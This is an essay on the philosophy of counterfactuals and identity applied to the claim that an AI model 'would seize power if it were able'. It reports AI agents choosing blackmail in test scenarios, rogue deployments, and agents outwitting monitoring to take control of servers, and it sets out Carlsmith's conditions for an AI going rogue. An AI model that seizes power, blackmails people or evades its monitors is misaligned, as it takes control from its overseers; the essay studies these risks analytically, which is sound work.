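# Conditionals about what an AI model would do if it were more capable than it is

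## What does it mean to say a model would seize power if it were able?

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that engineers set by training and that determine how the model responds to any input. The best-known examples are large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies also run these models as agents, giving them a task, software to use and considerable independence. Researchers who study the risks worry that an advanced agent might one day take resources or control that nobody meant it to have. They often express this worry as a sentence about an existing model: "This model would seize power if it were able." We will call this sentence the power claim.

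A clean record reveals little about whether a model is inclined to seize power, which is why people make claims about what it would do if it were able. A model that has never tried to take control of anything may have no inclination to do so, or it may have one but lack the skill to act on it, or be watched too closely for an attempt to get far. These cases look the same from the outside, and a developer who plans to build a much more capable model along the same lines would want to know which one is true.

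For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, studied the agents that leading AI companies use internally. It sorted the facts into means (what harmful things the agents could do), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the safeguards). METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The condition "if it were able" may therefore already be met for small-scale misconduct. It still matters a great deal for taking lasting control away from people, which is much harder.

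### The "if" in the claim

The claim that a model would seize power if it were able is a counterfactual, a conditional about what would be so if something not actually the case were the case. Philosophers and linguists have mostly studied counterfactuals using everyday examples. For instance, if you have a cold and stay out of the sea, a friend might say that evening, "If you had swum today, your cold would have got worse." The "if" part, that you swam, is the antecedent, and the worse cold is the consequent. To judge the remark, you think about a possible world, a complete way things could have been, in which you do swim. There are many such worlds, including some where you also sleep outside in the wet or a doctor cures your cold, but your friend doesn't mean those. Ana Arregui's survey *Counterfactuals*, which discusses this example, starts from the philosopher David Lewis's influential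 view that the relevant worlds are those that resemble the actual one as far as the antecedent permits.

The counterfactual "This model would seize power if it were able" is easy to confuse with an indicative conditional such as "If the next model is able to seize power, it will." Arregui reports an example of the difference from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. We are certain that one of two prisoners, bold Jones or timid Smith, will try to escape tonight. We would accept "If Jones doesn't try to escape, Smith will", because one of them is going to try. We would reject "If Jones were not to try, Smith would", because nothing about Smith supports it. The two claims about AI differ in the same way. The indicative is a forecast, and the reasons for it may hardly involve the present model. The counterfactual attributes to the present model a leaning toward seizing power that its lack of ability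 hides.

### Three ways of becoming able

The claim is hard to interpret largely because very different changes could make a model "able" to seize power. For example, a model might work as a coding agent at a software company where monitoring software would catch any attempt to copy the model's weights to an outside server.

On the opportunity reading of the power claim, the model stays the same and becomes able to seize power because its surroundings become easier to exploit, for example when monitoring fails. Much recent experimental work is close to this reading. *Agentic Misalignment*, from the AI company Anthropic, put models into scenarios that left them no harmless way to achieve their goals, and found that they consistently chose harm, including blackmail, over failure. The same models generally preferred ethical means where the scenario offered any. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi,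 Makins and colleagues, 2026) also kept the models the same and varied 12 features of the environment to measure the effect of each on unsanctioned behaviour.

On the equipment reading of "able," the model itself stays the same but gains tools or access that would let it seize power. For example, somebody might give the agent an administrator's password and a program for disabling alarms while the monitoring still works.

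On the capability reading, the company's defences and the agent's tools stay the same, and the obstacle is the model's own limited ability. For example, the model cannot keep a covert plan on course through several weeks of work, and the developer trains it further until the resulting model can. This reading matters most to people who look at today's models and worry about later ones, and it is the subject from here on. It is also the hardest to test, because the further training changes the model's weights. An evaluator can switch off a monitor or supply a tool and still observe the same model she asked about, but after months of further training she is observing a different model, or at least a changed one.

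The line between equipment and capability is a little blurry. A password is clearly equipment, but the scaffolding developers put around models, such as memory stores, standing instructions and programs that chain many calls to the model together, is harder to classify. One sensible convention is to count whatever evaluators hold fixed in every test as part of the model. Under that convention, the same weights with elaborate enough scaffolding count as a different model.

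Researchers who make claims of the same form as the power claim do not always make clear which reading they intend. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) object that current safety tests measure what a model can do without assessing "what it *would* do if endowed with high-risk capabilities". That sounds like the capability reading, but they gave the models simulated dangerous tools, and elsewhere they write "if given the means", so their experiment fits the equipment reading.

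The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, gives a clearer example of the capability reading: "As capabilities advance, these propensities may become more sophisticated". A propensity, in AI testing, is how likely a model is to take a given kind of action when it can. The sentence makes sense only if a tendency can persist while the model's abilities grow. But the report also says that unsafe propensities "tend to emerge unpredictably as models scale". If so, a larger model's tendency to seek power could be new, rather than something hidden in the smaller model.

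### What it is for a model to have an ability

All three readings rely on the idea that a model has or lacks an ability, which needs a clearer definition. An old philosophical analysis treats ability itself as conditional: a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. Applying this to a language model requires defining what "trying" would mean for it, preferably without assuming that it has intentions.

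On one philosophical account, a model is able to do a task if there are some background conditions (a way of wording the prompt, a way of sampling the output) under which, across many test questions, the model reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. For example, suppose a model outputs 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, its answer should change if you change 23 to 24, but stay the same if you reword the original question as "the sum of 23 and 34". If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be correct, but it would not change with the numbers, so it would be no evidence that the model can add.

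The account separates trying from succeeding, a distinction the power claim needs. For instance, developers use human feedback to train models not to produce hate speech. On this account, such training leaves the ability mostly intact but makes the model far less likely to try, which would explain why clever prompts can bring the behaviour back. A filter that blocks every harmful output hides an ability in much the same way, and removing the filter changes the model's opportunities. When ability is understood this way, the power claim has one conditional nested inside another: if it were the case that the model would succeed at seizing power if it tried, then it would try.

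The account has trouble with a model whose safety training is so thorough that no prompt could get it to try. If such a model would succeed were it to try, the account implies that it is able to do something it can never set out to do, which seems wrong. One might also doubt that there is a definite answer to whether it would succeed, given how thin this notion of trying is.

### What else has to be true of the agent

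Ability alone doesn't determine what a model would do, just as plenty of people could do terrible things and don't. In February 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, listed the conditions that must hold before an AI would "go rogue", meaning seek power in problematic ways that nobody intended. The list appears in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*

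Some of his conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to search over plans and choose among them, and its behaviour must result from this planning. It must stay coherent enough to carry out a plan, and the plans it considers must include a rogue one. Other conditions concern motivation. The AI must care about bringing about some outcome in the world, over a long enough period for it to win power and use it. Incentives matter too, because even an AI that meets all these conditions will go rogue only if it judges its best rogue option better than its best alternative.

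Carlsmith illustrates the incentives with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She puts her chance of getting away with it at about even. Success would bring her $10 million and a life on the run. What she does depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money in those circumstances, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she dreads getting caught. In rough expected-value terms, let $p$ be her chance of success, $A$ the worth of the prize to her, $I$ how much she minds the path to it, $F$ how bad failure would be, and $S$ the worth of carrying on as normal. She steals if

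$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S.$$

With made-up values of $A = 10$, $I = 4$, $F = 8$ and $S = 1$, the left side is −1 at even odds, and she goes to work as usual. If she becomes a much better hacker and $p$ rises to 0.95, the left side is 5.3 and she steals, even though her desires and scruples haven't changed.

This is probably the most plausible picture behind the power claim. The model has the motives all along, and greater ability leads it to act on them. But $p$ could have risen just as much because the company let its security lapse. Carlsmith treats an AI's options as depending jointly on its capabilities, its environment and its beliefs about the world, so a new opportunity and a gain in capability can change its decision in the same way. That may be why people so easily switch between reading "able" as "more capable" and reading it as "given the opportunity".

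The readings differ on the agency conditions. A weaker payment system doesn't make the employee a better planner, but a general gain in capability probably would make an AI one. The AI might plan where it formerly didn't, stick to a plan it would once have dropped, or think of a rogue option that its search had never turned up. Carlsmith notes that an AI's search can miss rogue plans it would have rejected anyway, but can also miss plans it would have liked. If a model has behaved well because it missed a plan it would have liked, greater capability could lead it to find that plan.

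Motivation seems different, because being more capable does not by itself make an agent care about outcomes it was indifferent to before. Whether real training could raise an AI's abilities without changing its motives is a separate question. The time condition depends on both motivation and capability. How far ahead an AI must care depends on how fast it can gain and use power, so a faster agent might meet the condition even if it cares no further ahead than it did before. Carlsmith thinks that existing agents already meet several of the agency and motivation conditions, at least in weak forms. He finds it harder to judge whether they consider rogue options and whether they care far enough ahead.

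Strong scruples can also keep the employee honest however skilled she is. If $I$ is 9.5, she stays honest even when success is certain, because 10 − 9.5 is less than 1. Greater ability would then make a difference only by opening up a path that she minds less, or a prize worth more to her. Carlsmith's reconstruction of the classic argument for AI takeover relies on ability having this kind of effect. The argument features a superintelligent AI with a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world completely. The risk of failure hardly affects such an AI's choice, because success is nearly certain. Its inhibitions hardly affect the choice either, because among so many paths to power it will probably find one that they don't rule out. A slight preference for having taken over is then enough for it to seize power. Carlsmith is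 less sure about the inhibitions, and thinks that developers with good control over them might still block most of the paths.

"Able" comes in degrees, and the claim that a model would seize power if it were able can be true at one degree and false at another. Carlsmith observes that you could perhaps rob your local drug store and get away with it, but whether you have reason to try depends partly on how hard it would be. The employee with the milder scruples would steal if she could do it easily, but not if she had only an even chance of success.

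That comparison involves the same employee in both cases, but we can't assume the same of an AI model. The account of ability above identifies a model by its weights and architecture, so further training, strictly speaking, produces a different model. Carlsmith's tentative rule, which counts each copy of a set of weights as one AI, has the same implication, though he suspects it will give some counterintuitive results. On the capability reading, then, is the system that would or would not seize power still the same agent as the original model? And since a model could become able to seize power to many different degrees and through many different courses of training, is there any fact of the matter about what that system would do?

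## Which possible situation decides whether the claim is true?

We need to know which possible world the power claim is about before we can tell whether the agent that seizes power, or declines to, is the model we started with. The philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) gave the standard answer, that a counterfactual depends on the closest world where its antecedent is true, meaning the one most like ours in the respects that count.

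Stalnaker started from a procedure for deciding whether to accept a conditional, which Arregui quotes in her survey. You add the antecedent to your beliefs as a hypothesis, adjust your other beliefs just enough to stay consistent, and check whether the consequent comes out true. His truth condition puts worlds in the place of beliefs. Let $A > C$ stand for "if $A$ were so, $C$ would be so", and let $f(A, w)$ be the world closest to $w$ among those where $A$ holds. Then

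$$A > C \text{ is true at } w \text{ just when } C \text{ is true at } f(A, w).$$

Lewis compared worlds directly. On his account $A > C$ is true at $w$ when some world where $A$ and $C$ both hold is closer to $w$ than every world where $A$ holds and $C$ fails. If $x <_w y$ means that $x$ is closer to $w$ than $y$ is, the condition is

$$\exists x\,[\,x \models A \wedge C \ \text{ and }\ x <_w y \text{ for every } y \models A \wedge \neg C\,].$$

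Both also counted $A > C$ as true when no possible world makes $A$ true. So if a more capable version of this very model is impossible, their accounts make every conditional about what it would do true.

Lewis and Stalnaker disagreed about whether several worlds can tie for closest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Constraints on Similarity* discusses a speaker aged 32 who wonders how old she would be if she were older. Lewis thought that many worlds could tie for closest here, so "If I were older, I would be 35" and "If I were older, I wouldn't be 35" are both false. Stalnaker insisted on a single closest world but treated the choice among the candidates as vague, which leaves such claims without a settled truth value. Suppose an AI model seizes power in half of the closest worlds where it is able to. On Lewis's account, it is false that the model would seize power if it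 were able to, but it is also false that it wouldn't, so the falsity of the first claim doesn't show that the model would refrain.

Lewis and Stalnaker also disagreed about whether there has to be a closest world. Lewis imagined a line one inch long and asked how long it would be if it were more than an inch. However slightly you lengthen it, a smaller increase would resemble the actual line more, so no such world is closest. Stalnaker replied that people ignore differences below some threshold, such as a millimetre. Ability comes in degrees too, so if closeness in ability counts, the closest worlds are ones where the model is only just capable enough, which is far short of the superintelligence in the classic takeover argument.

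### Adding a condition can reverse the verdict

Suppose the power claim is true of some model. On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, a longer version of the claim can still be false: "This model would seize power if it were able after training to be honest." This is so even though a model that is able after honesty training is able. Let $A$ be that the model is able, $H$ that it has had the honesty training, and $S$ that it seizes power. The closest worlds where $A$ holds might be ones where the developer ran its usual training for longer and the model acts on a motive it had all along. Worlds where $A$ and $H$ both hold differ from ours in one more respect and may be less similar to ours overall. If the honesty training removes the motive in the closest of those worlds, then $A > S$ is true and $(A \wedge H) > S$ is false.

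Further conditions can reverse the verdict again. If the honesty training only taught the model to hide its dishonesty, the model might seize power after all. Lewis made this pattern famous with sequences like the one about an Olympic athlete. She would win the race, but she would not win if she had a broken leg, and she would win if she had a broken leg and were racing snails.

A developer who replies "but we would train it to be honest" has therefore not necessarily contradicted the power claim. But if the developer routinely gives every model honesty training, the closest worlds where the model is able probably already include that training. Adding it to the antecedent would then change nothing, and the short and long claims would be either both true or both false. The dispute would then be about what the closest worlds contain.

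The linguist Irene Heim observed that such pairs of remarks sound much worse in reverse order. Once somebody has said that the athlete would lose with a broken leg, it is hard to accept the unqualified claim "If she were an Olympic athlete, she would win." Some philosophers conclude that a counterfactual is true only if its consequent holds in every relevant world where its antecedent holds, and that mentioning a new possibility makes it relevant. On that view, the developer's reply does undermine the power claim, at least for the rest of the conversation. Defenders of Lewis's approach explain the effect differently, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the debate as open.

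### Three worlds in which the model is able

Everything so far depends on what makes one world closer than another. Lewis first suggested ordinary overall similarity, and Kit Fine produced a counterexample in 1975. "If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war" seems true. Yet a world where he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles looks much more like ours than one that suffers a nuclear war. In 1979 Lewis answered with a ranking of what counts, most important first:

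1. Avoid large, widespread and varied breaches of the laws of nature ("big miracles").
2. Maximise the stretch of space and time that matches the actual world exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law ("little miracles").
4. Approximate match in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

The short circuit takes a further small miracle, and all it gains is approximate match, so the world with the war is closer.

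We can apply the ranking to the power claim using the earlier example of the coding agent at a software company, where "power" means control of the company's servers. At noon on Tuesday the agent can't get that control because the monitoring software would stop it. Here are three worlds where it can get it.

In one possible world, the defences fail because the monitor crashes. History matches ours until a few seconds before noon, when one bit in the monitor's memory flips, contrary to the laws of physics, and causes the crash. The agent's weights are unchanged.

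In another possible situation, history again matches ours until seconds before noon, when the weights in the server's memory change to those of a more capable model, in violation of the laws of nature.

In the last situation, training goes differently. Last autumn, a neuron in an engineer's brain fires in violation of the laws of nature, and she decides on a longer training run. Everything after that follows the laws and leads to a model that, by Tuesday, can outwit the monitor.

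| | Defences fail | Weights change | Training went differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large breaches of law | None | Arguably one | None |
| Exact match of history | Until seconds before noon | Until seconds before noon | Until last autumn |
| Small breaches of law | One | A great many, unless they add up to a large one | One |
| Approximate match | Same model, weaker defences | Different model, same defences | Different model, similar defences |

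The crash and the engineer's decision need no large breach of the laws of nature. The change of weights is harder to classify. It takes a separate breach for each of perhaps billions of numbers, but the breaches are all alike and happen inside a few machines, whereas Lewis's big miracles are widespread and varied. If we count the change as large, the world with changed weights is further from ours than the other two. Of those two, the world with the crash is closer, because it matches ours exactly for months longer than the world with different training. If we count the change of weights as small, the world with the crash is still the closest, because it needs one breach rather than billions. Either way, the closest of the three is the world where the crash makes the defences fail, so on Lewis's standards the bare power claim is about the model's opportunities.

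A smaller change, one flipped bit in a file path, could make the server load the weights of a more capable model that the company already has. But it would be odd to say that the agent had then become more capable, when the server had replaced it with something else.

The result also depends on how much power is at stake. One crash might give an agent control of a company's servers, but not lasting control over governments and armies. That would require many kinds of defences to fail in many places at once, which looks like a big miracle, so a world where training went differently would be closer. Exact match favours the latest departure from actual history that would produce a capable enough model, but a takeover on that scale might require a departure several years back. By Tuesday, many things besides the model would then be different, probably including the defences.

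Safety researchers usually have a slightly different situation in mind, in which the developer builds the more capable system by continuing with its current methods. They want to know whether that system would act on motives already present in today's model. Lewis's ranking gives almost no weight to preserving those motives, because the two models' aims would match only approximately.

An example from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser suggests that Lewis gave such facts too little weight. You decline to bet on a coin toss, the coin lands heads, and somebody says, "If you had bet heads, you would have won." We accept this and hold the result of the toss fixed, although Lewis's ranking gives us no good reason to, and he admitted that he did not know what to make of such cases. The example doesn't clearly justify holding the model's aims fixed too, because the training that makes a model more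 capable may well influence its aims, while your bet has no influence on the coin.

Chance causes a separate difficulty. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Lewis restricted the ranking to deterministic worlds. In an indeterministic world, a history that has diverged from ours can generally come to match it perfectly again without breaking any law. A world where the monitor crashes and chance events then erase every trace of the crash could therefore rank as closer than one where the agent takes advantage of the crash. The initial divergence might not break a law either, since if stray physical events can flip bits by chance, even the change of weights could be an extremely improbable accident. Lewis returned to indeterministic worlds in 1986.

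Lewis offered the ranking as a standard way of resolving the vagueness of similarity, but context can call for a different one. For example, context decides whether we say that Caesar, had he been in command in Korea, would have used catapults or the atom bomb. A researcher can legitimately mean the world in which the model was trained differently, but she needs to say so, because readers using the default ranking would consider a different situation.

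A developer might say instead, "If this model were able to seize power, we would have trained it much more carefully." Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual, because it is about what earlier conditions would have led to the antecedent. Frank Jackson's example is a thrill-seeking friend on the edge of a roof with no net below. It seems right that she would fall to her death if she jumped. It also seems right that if she had jumped, she would have put up a net first. The second claim is true because she is sensible, but she could still die if she slipped. Similarly, the developer's claim describes how careful the developer is, not what the model would do if it became able to seize power without the developer having planned for it.

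### If the model were to become able

A forward-looking version, "If this model were to become able to seize power, it would," avoids most of these difficulties because ordinary further training can make its antecedent true. We can keep the whole actual past and suppose that the developer starts another training run next month. If the world is deterministic and the developer will never in fact train the model again, a world where it does must still depart from the laws somewhere. But a slight difference in somebody's decision is enough, and the weights can then change through ordinary training.

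If the developer goes ahead and the model becomes able to seize power, what the model then does can settle whether the claim is true. Stalnaker and Lewis both assumed "strong centering", the principle that each world is closer to itself than any other world is to it. The actual world would then be the closest one where the model becomes able to seize power, so the claim would be true if the model seized power and false otherwise.

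Strong centering may make the claim too easy to verify. Suppose a bug in the last week of training gives the model a desire for control that it entirely lacked before, and it seizes power. Strong centering makes it true of today's model that it would seize power if it became able to, even though the cause is a bug that has not happened yet. Some philosophers prefer "weak centering", on which the actual world is always among the closest worlds but others may be equally close. The claim would then be true only if the model also seized power in any equally close worlds where the bug never occurs.

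Lewis set aside many forward-looking conditionals, such as "If our ground troops entered Laos next year, there would be trouble" (quoted by Arregui), which he thought had the truth conditions of an indicative. If the forward-looking power claim works the same way, it is closer to a forecast and may no longer attribute a hidden leaning to the present model. The forecast would also be partly about the developer. The closest future in which the model becomes capable enough is presumably one where the developer follows its actual plans, so the claim may be false only because the developer intends to add honesty training.

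The forward-looking form is not always available either. Arregui notes that the Laos sentence sounds wrong as a reply to someone who has just said that the troops will come home next year. The natural reply is "If our troops had entered Laos next year, there would have been trouble." Likewise, once a developer has announced that it will retire a model without training it further, people will tend to say "if it had become able", and we again have to choose which possible past the claim is about.

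### Varying the model or varying its overseers

Nelson Goodman noticed in 1947 that the wording of an antecedent can matter even when its truth conditions stay the same. In a slightly altered version of his example, "If New York City were in Georgia, it would be in the South" seems true, but "If Georgia included New York City, the city would be in the South" seems false, since we imagine Georgia stretching north. Yet New York City is in Georgia in exactly the worlds where Georgia includes New York City. On Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, the closest of those worlds should be the same for both sentences, so the sentences should have the same truth value.

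*Change the Subject* (McHugh 2026) shows that such pairs are common. In one example, Alice is 25, Bob is 15, and a bar admits only people over 21. "If Bob were older than Alice, they could both enter" sounds true, but "If Alice were younger than Bob, they could both enter" sounds false. McHugh generalises that we tend to let the grammatical subject's properties vary and keep the object's as they actually are.

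"If the model could overcome its overseers, it would seize power" and "If the overseers could no longer contain the model, it would seize power" have antecedents that are true in much the same worlds. But by McHugh's rule, we evaluate the first by imagining a stronger model facing overseers who are as vigilant as they actually are, and the second by imagining weaker overseers and an unchanged model. So the grammar of the first sentence supports the capability reading, even where Lewis's ranking favours a situation in which the defences fail.

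The rule applies only when the antecedent can come true with the object unchanged. Polgár beat Anand at chess. "If Anand had won against Polgár" and "If Polgár had lost against Anand" describe the same possible situations, because Anand cannot win while Polgár keeps her victory. "If the model overcame its overseers" is similar, since the overseers would have to lose. "Could overcome" is more like "older than" because it compares the two sides, so the model's strength can grow while the overseers' strength stays the same.

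The power claim usually reads "if it were able", with no object. McHugh suggests that a simple sentence is by default about how its subject stands on one dimension, such as height for "taller" or location for "near". For "able", that dimension would be ability. But the agent's ability to take over the servers depends on the monitoring software as well as on the agent, so the grammar indicates that we should vary the agent's ability but not whether to do so by changing the agent or the software. "Able to overcome the monitoring as it now stands" would make clear that the software stays fixed.

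McHugh's preferred explanation raises a more serious problem. On this theory we let what the antecedent is about vary at a chosen time, run the laws forward from there, attach the actual past, and keep the worlds where the antecedent holds, however large a miracle they require. If we vary the weights, we keep every setting on which the model could overcome its overseers, whether its aims are gentle or ruthless. McHugh leaves open whether the consequent must hold in all of these worlds or only in a selected one. If it must hold in all of them, the power claim is false of practically every model. We would like to vary the model's abilities and leave its aims alone, but the same weights determine both.

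Lewis explained Goodman's pair differently, using counterparts. An individual's counterpart in another world is the one that stands in for it there because the two are alike in the relevant respects. Lewis proposed that we apply a looser standard of resemblance to the subject than to the object. McHugh objects that the idea of similarity gives us no reason to expect this, and Lewis conceded that he could not say in general how grammar and context select the standard. If he was right, a model fairly different from the present one could stand in for it in "if the model could overcome its overseers", while the overseers' counterparts would have to be very like the actual people.

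### Many routes to being able

A lapse in monitoring, a new tool or further training could each make the model able, so "the model is able" is true in the same worlds as a long "or" sentence listing the ways it could become able. One recent approach to counterfactuals represents the world as a set of variables linked by equations. To evaluate a counterfactual, you set the antecedent's variable by hand, cut it off from whatever normally determines it, and update everything that depends on it. If you do this to the model's ability, its weights, its tools and the company's defences all keep their actual values, but the model is able anyway. So you have to intervene instead on one of the things that ability depends on, and "able" doesn't specify which.

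Counterfactuals with "or" in the antecedent often seem to cover every option. Lewis's *Possible Worlds Rejoinder* discusses a sentence to the effect that Kennedy would be alive if Oswald had not fired or if Kennedy had been in a bullet-proof car. We infer from it that either change alone would have saved him. Philosophers call this inference simplification of disjunctive antecedents:

$$(A \vee B) > C \ \text{ entails } \ (A > C) \wedge (B > C).$$

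If this inference applies to the power claim, the claim implies that the model would seize power after a lapse in monitoring, with better tools, and after further training. That is a very strong claim, and it would be false of a model that would exploit a lapse but would not seize power after further training. On Lewis's truth conditions the inference fails, since only the closest route counts. The power claim could then be true because of the lapse alone, and we could not infer from it what further training would produce.

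Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen gave a well-known counterexample to simplification. Suppose that Spain leaned toward the Axis in the Second World War. Then if Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis. But it does not follow that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. Lassiter (2018) also argues that the principle needs restricting, in *Complex sentential operators refute unrestricted Simplification of Disjunctive Antecedents*.

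Simplification also conflicts with the earlier point about honesty training. "The model is able" is logically equivalent to "the model is able and has had honesty training, or is able and has not". If we can swap equivalent antecedents and then simplify, "it would seize power if it were able" implies "it would seize power if it were able and had had honesty training". Lewis and Stalnaker rejected this inference. To keep simplification, one can give up the swap, as McHugh does because of Goodman's pair.

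Stalnaker's assumption of a single closest world creates another conflict because it guarantees conditional excluded middle, the principle that either "if $A$, $C$ would be so" or "if $A$, $C$ would not be so" is true. Suppose a model would seize power if a lapse in monitoring made it able to, but would refrain if further training did. By conditional excluded middle, either it would seize power if it became able by one route or the other, or it would refrain. By simplification, it must then do the same on both routes, which contradicts the supposition. Cariani and Goldstein, in *Homogenous Alternative Semantics*, find the two principles nearly incompatible and develop a theory within the narrow range of options that remains.

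Even people who accept simplification don't have to apply it to "able", which contains no "or". McHugh describes two blocks on separate patches of grass with a path between them. We accept that both would still be on grass "if A were beside B or B were beside A", because we imagine moving one block at a time. We don't accept that both would be on grass "if A and B were beside each other", since they might meet on the path. On a popular view that McHugh draws on, "or" presents separate alternatives that we suppose one at a time, and a sentence without "or" presents only one.

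"If it were able" is probably like "if A and B were beside each other", so making the power claim doesn't commit anyone to all the routes, or to any particular one. A researcher who means all of them can write "if it became able, whether through a lapse in monitoring, new tools or further training". She would then be making three claims, and evidence for one might do little to support the others.

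## Would the more capable model be the same agent?

A researcher who asks what today's model would do after further training wants to know about that particular model, not just any capable system. The philosopher Saul Kripke analyzed this kind of talk in the 1970 lectures that became *Naming and Necessity*. When we say that Nixon might have lost the 1968 election, we are talking about Nixon himself, the man who won, and not about somebody in another possible world who resembles him. Kripke thought that a name picks out the same thing in every world where that thing exists.

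Kripke also defended the necessity of identity, which Ruth Barcan Marcus had proved in an earlier form in 1947. If $a$ and $b$ are one thing, they could not have been two. The argument is short:

1. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so $\Box(a = a)$, where $\Box$ means "necessarily".
2. If $a = b$, then whatever is true of $a$ is true of $b$.
3. Being necessarily identical to $a$ is true of $a$. So if $a = b$, it is true of $b$ as well: $a = b \rightarrow \Box(a = b)$.

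The morning star and the evening star are both the planet Venus. Astronomers had to discover this, but that one planet could not have been two planets. On the usual assumptions about necessity, two different things also could not have been one.

On this view, "the same agent" means strict identity. Unlike resemblance, identity doesn't come in degrees, so a system that behaves 95% like our model is not 95% identical to it. Identity also carries over from step to step, which is a problem for AI because training consists of many tiny updates to the weights. If each update preserves the agent, then so do a million of them, however different the final model is. If the final model is a different agent, some single tiny update must have replaced the old one. Copying raises another problem, because a developer can duplicate a set of weights, then train one copy to be honest and the other to win at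 any cost. If both results were identical to the original, they would be identical to each other, and they clearly aren't. Lewis's counterparts avoid these problems because a counterpart can stand in for the original without being identical to it.

Kripke thought that when we talk about Nixon in another possible world, we start with Nixon and ask what could have happened to him, rather than searching that world for somebody who matches him. So we need to know what "this model" refers to, and then whether that thing could have been much more capable.

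### The weights

On the simplest view, "this model" refers to the weights, together with the architecture that determines how a computer uses them. A list of numbers could not have contained different numbers, any more than 7 could have been even, so further training produces a different list. The model could then have had better tools or weaker overseers, but it could not have been more capable in itself. The antecedent of the power claim would therefore be impossible on the capability reading.

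David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, rejects this candidate for a different purpose. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers (2026) argues that users talk to neither the abstract model nor the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his reasons for setting the abstract model aside: it need not be running anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies too much between conversations for us to attribute one coherent character to it.

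One could instead say that the weights make up the agent at a given time, as cells make up an animal, which remains the same animal as it replaces its cells and learns new skills. On this picture the agent began when its training began, and the engineer in the earlier example who decides on a longer run is training the same agent for longer. This fits Kripke's view that a thing could not have had a different origin but could have had a very different later life. The comparison does not solve the problem of the two copies, because animals are not duplicated partway through their lives. It also gives us no reason to expect the agent's aims to survive, because children often grow up to want quite different things.

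### Threads

Chalmers thinks we talk to a virtual entity bound to a thread, meaning one continuing conversation with its memory. He calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", to leave open whether it has a real mind. According to Beckmann and Butlin, his criteria are that the entity should do the interacting, last through the conversation, be a single unified system, and have a coherent set of the beliefs and desires it appears to have. A thread can continue even when the model changes. If a company sends a user's easy questions to a small model and her hard ones to a more powerful model, Chalmers thinks she is still talking to one entity.

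So a thread could easily have been much more capable. Suppose the software company hands the coding agent's task, with all its notes and messages, to a much stronger model. The thread continues, and it can now outwit the monitoring software. But whether it tries to depends mostly on the stronger model's aims. Apart from whatever the notes pass on, we would learn very little about the original model, which was the one we were worried about.

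Beckmann and Butlin think that a change of model ends one mind and starts another. They base this on how language models work. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it processes, it stores vectors that later steps can use. By their count, a prediction at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, draws on 64,000 of these connections to earlier tokens, each carrying a signal of 128 numbers. Some of the connections carry something like an intention. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line to rhyme with it. An internal feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the second line, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

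A different model can't use the stored vectors, which work only with the weights that computed them. It has to process the transcript from the beginning and build its own, and it may well end up with another rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the "virtual instance", which is one model running on one conversation. But a virtual instance can't continue with different weights, so it couldn't have been more capable through further training either.

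Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that any agent lasts through a conversation. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he argues that chatbots create a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Each step in a conversation is processed separately, perhaps in Vancouver, then Virginia, then Texas, and only the written record connects the steps. He compares this to seeing a different doctor at every appointment. Each one reads the notes from the last visit, but detailed notes don't make them the same doctor. If Birch is right, the power claim has a problem even before we add any capability, because there is no lasting agent for it to be about.

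The usual reply draws on Derek Parfit, who analysed a person's survival in terms of psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, keeping a belief or carrying out an earlier intention. Overlapping chains of these connections link you to your younger self even if you have forgotten most of what happened to you. On this kind of view, a change of hardware doesn't matter. Keeling and Street (2026) point out in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that Birch's doctors have different memories and dispositions, whereas two running copies of a model do not. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, memories included, she would presumably be psychologically continuous with the first. Beckmann and Butlin add that when a conversation moves to another server running the same model, the new server recomputes almost exactly the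 same internal states, including any planned rhyme.

I find this reply persuasive for copies of a single model, but the power claim depends on it also working for a system with different weights. Keeling and Street accept that the point about duplicates doesn't cover a conversation that moves between models of different sizes, though they leave open whether it could cover a move to a sufficiently similar model. A model that has just become able to outwit its overseers may not be similar enough.

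Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters in survival, and that psychological continuity matters even without identity. Continuity suits AI training better than identity does, because it comes in degrees and one agent can be continuous with two later ones. But relying on continuity changes the question from whether the more capable model would be the same agent to how much of the present model would remain in it.

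### Characters and personas

Keeling and Street mainly argue that Birch looks for the mind in the wrong place. In their view, the character a user talks to doesn't belong to any one model but emerges from the conversation itself, as the user and the model each try to predict the other. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". In the Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider travels across the grid. Only the cells exist at the lowest level, but we can describe the grid much more briefly in terms of gliders and still predict it well. Similarly, if we can predict a conversation efficiently only by crediting the character with beliefs and desires, then on Dennett's view it has them. Keeling and Street claim only that this is plausible, and they don't defend Dennett's view of the mind.

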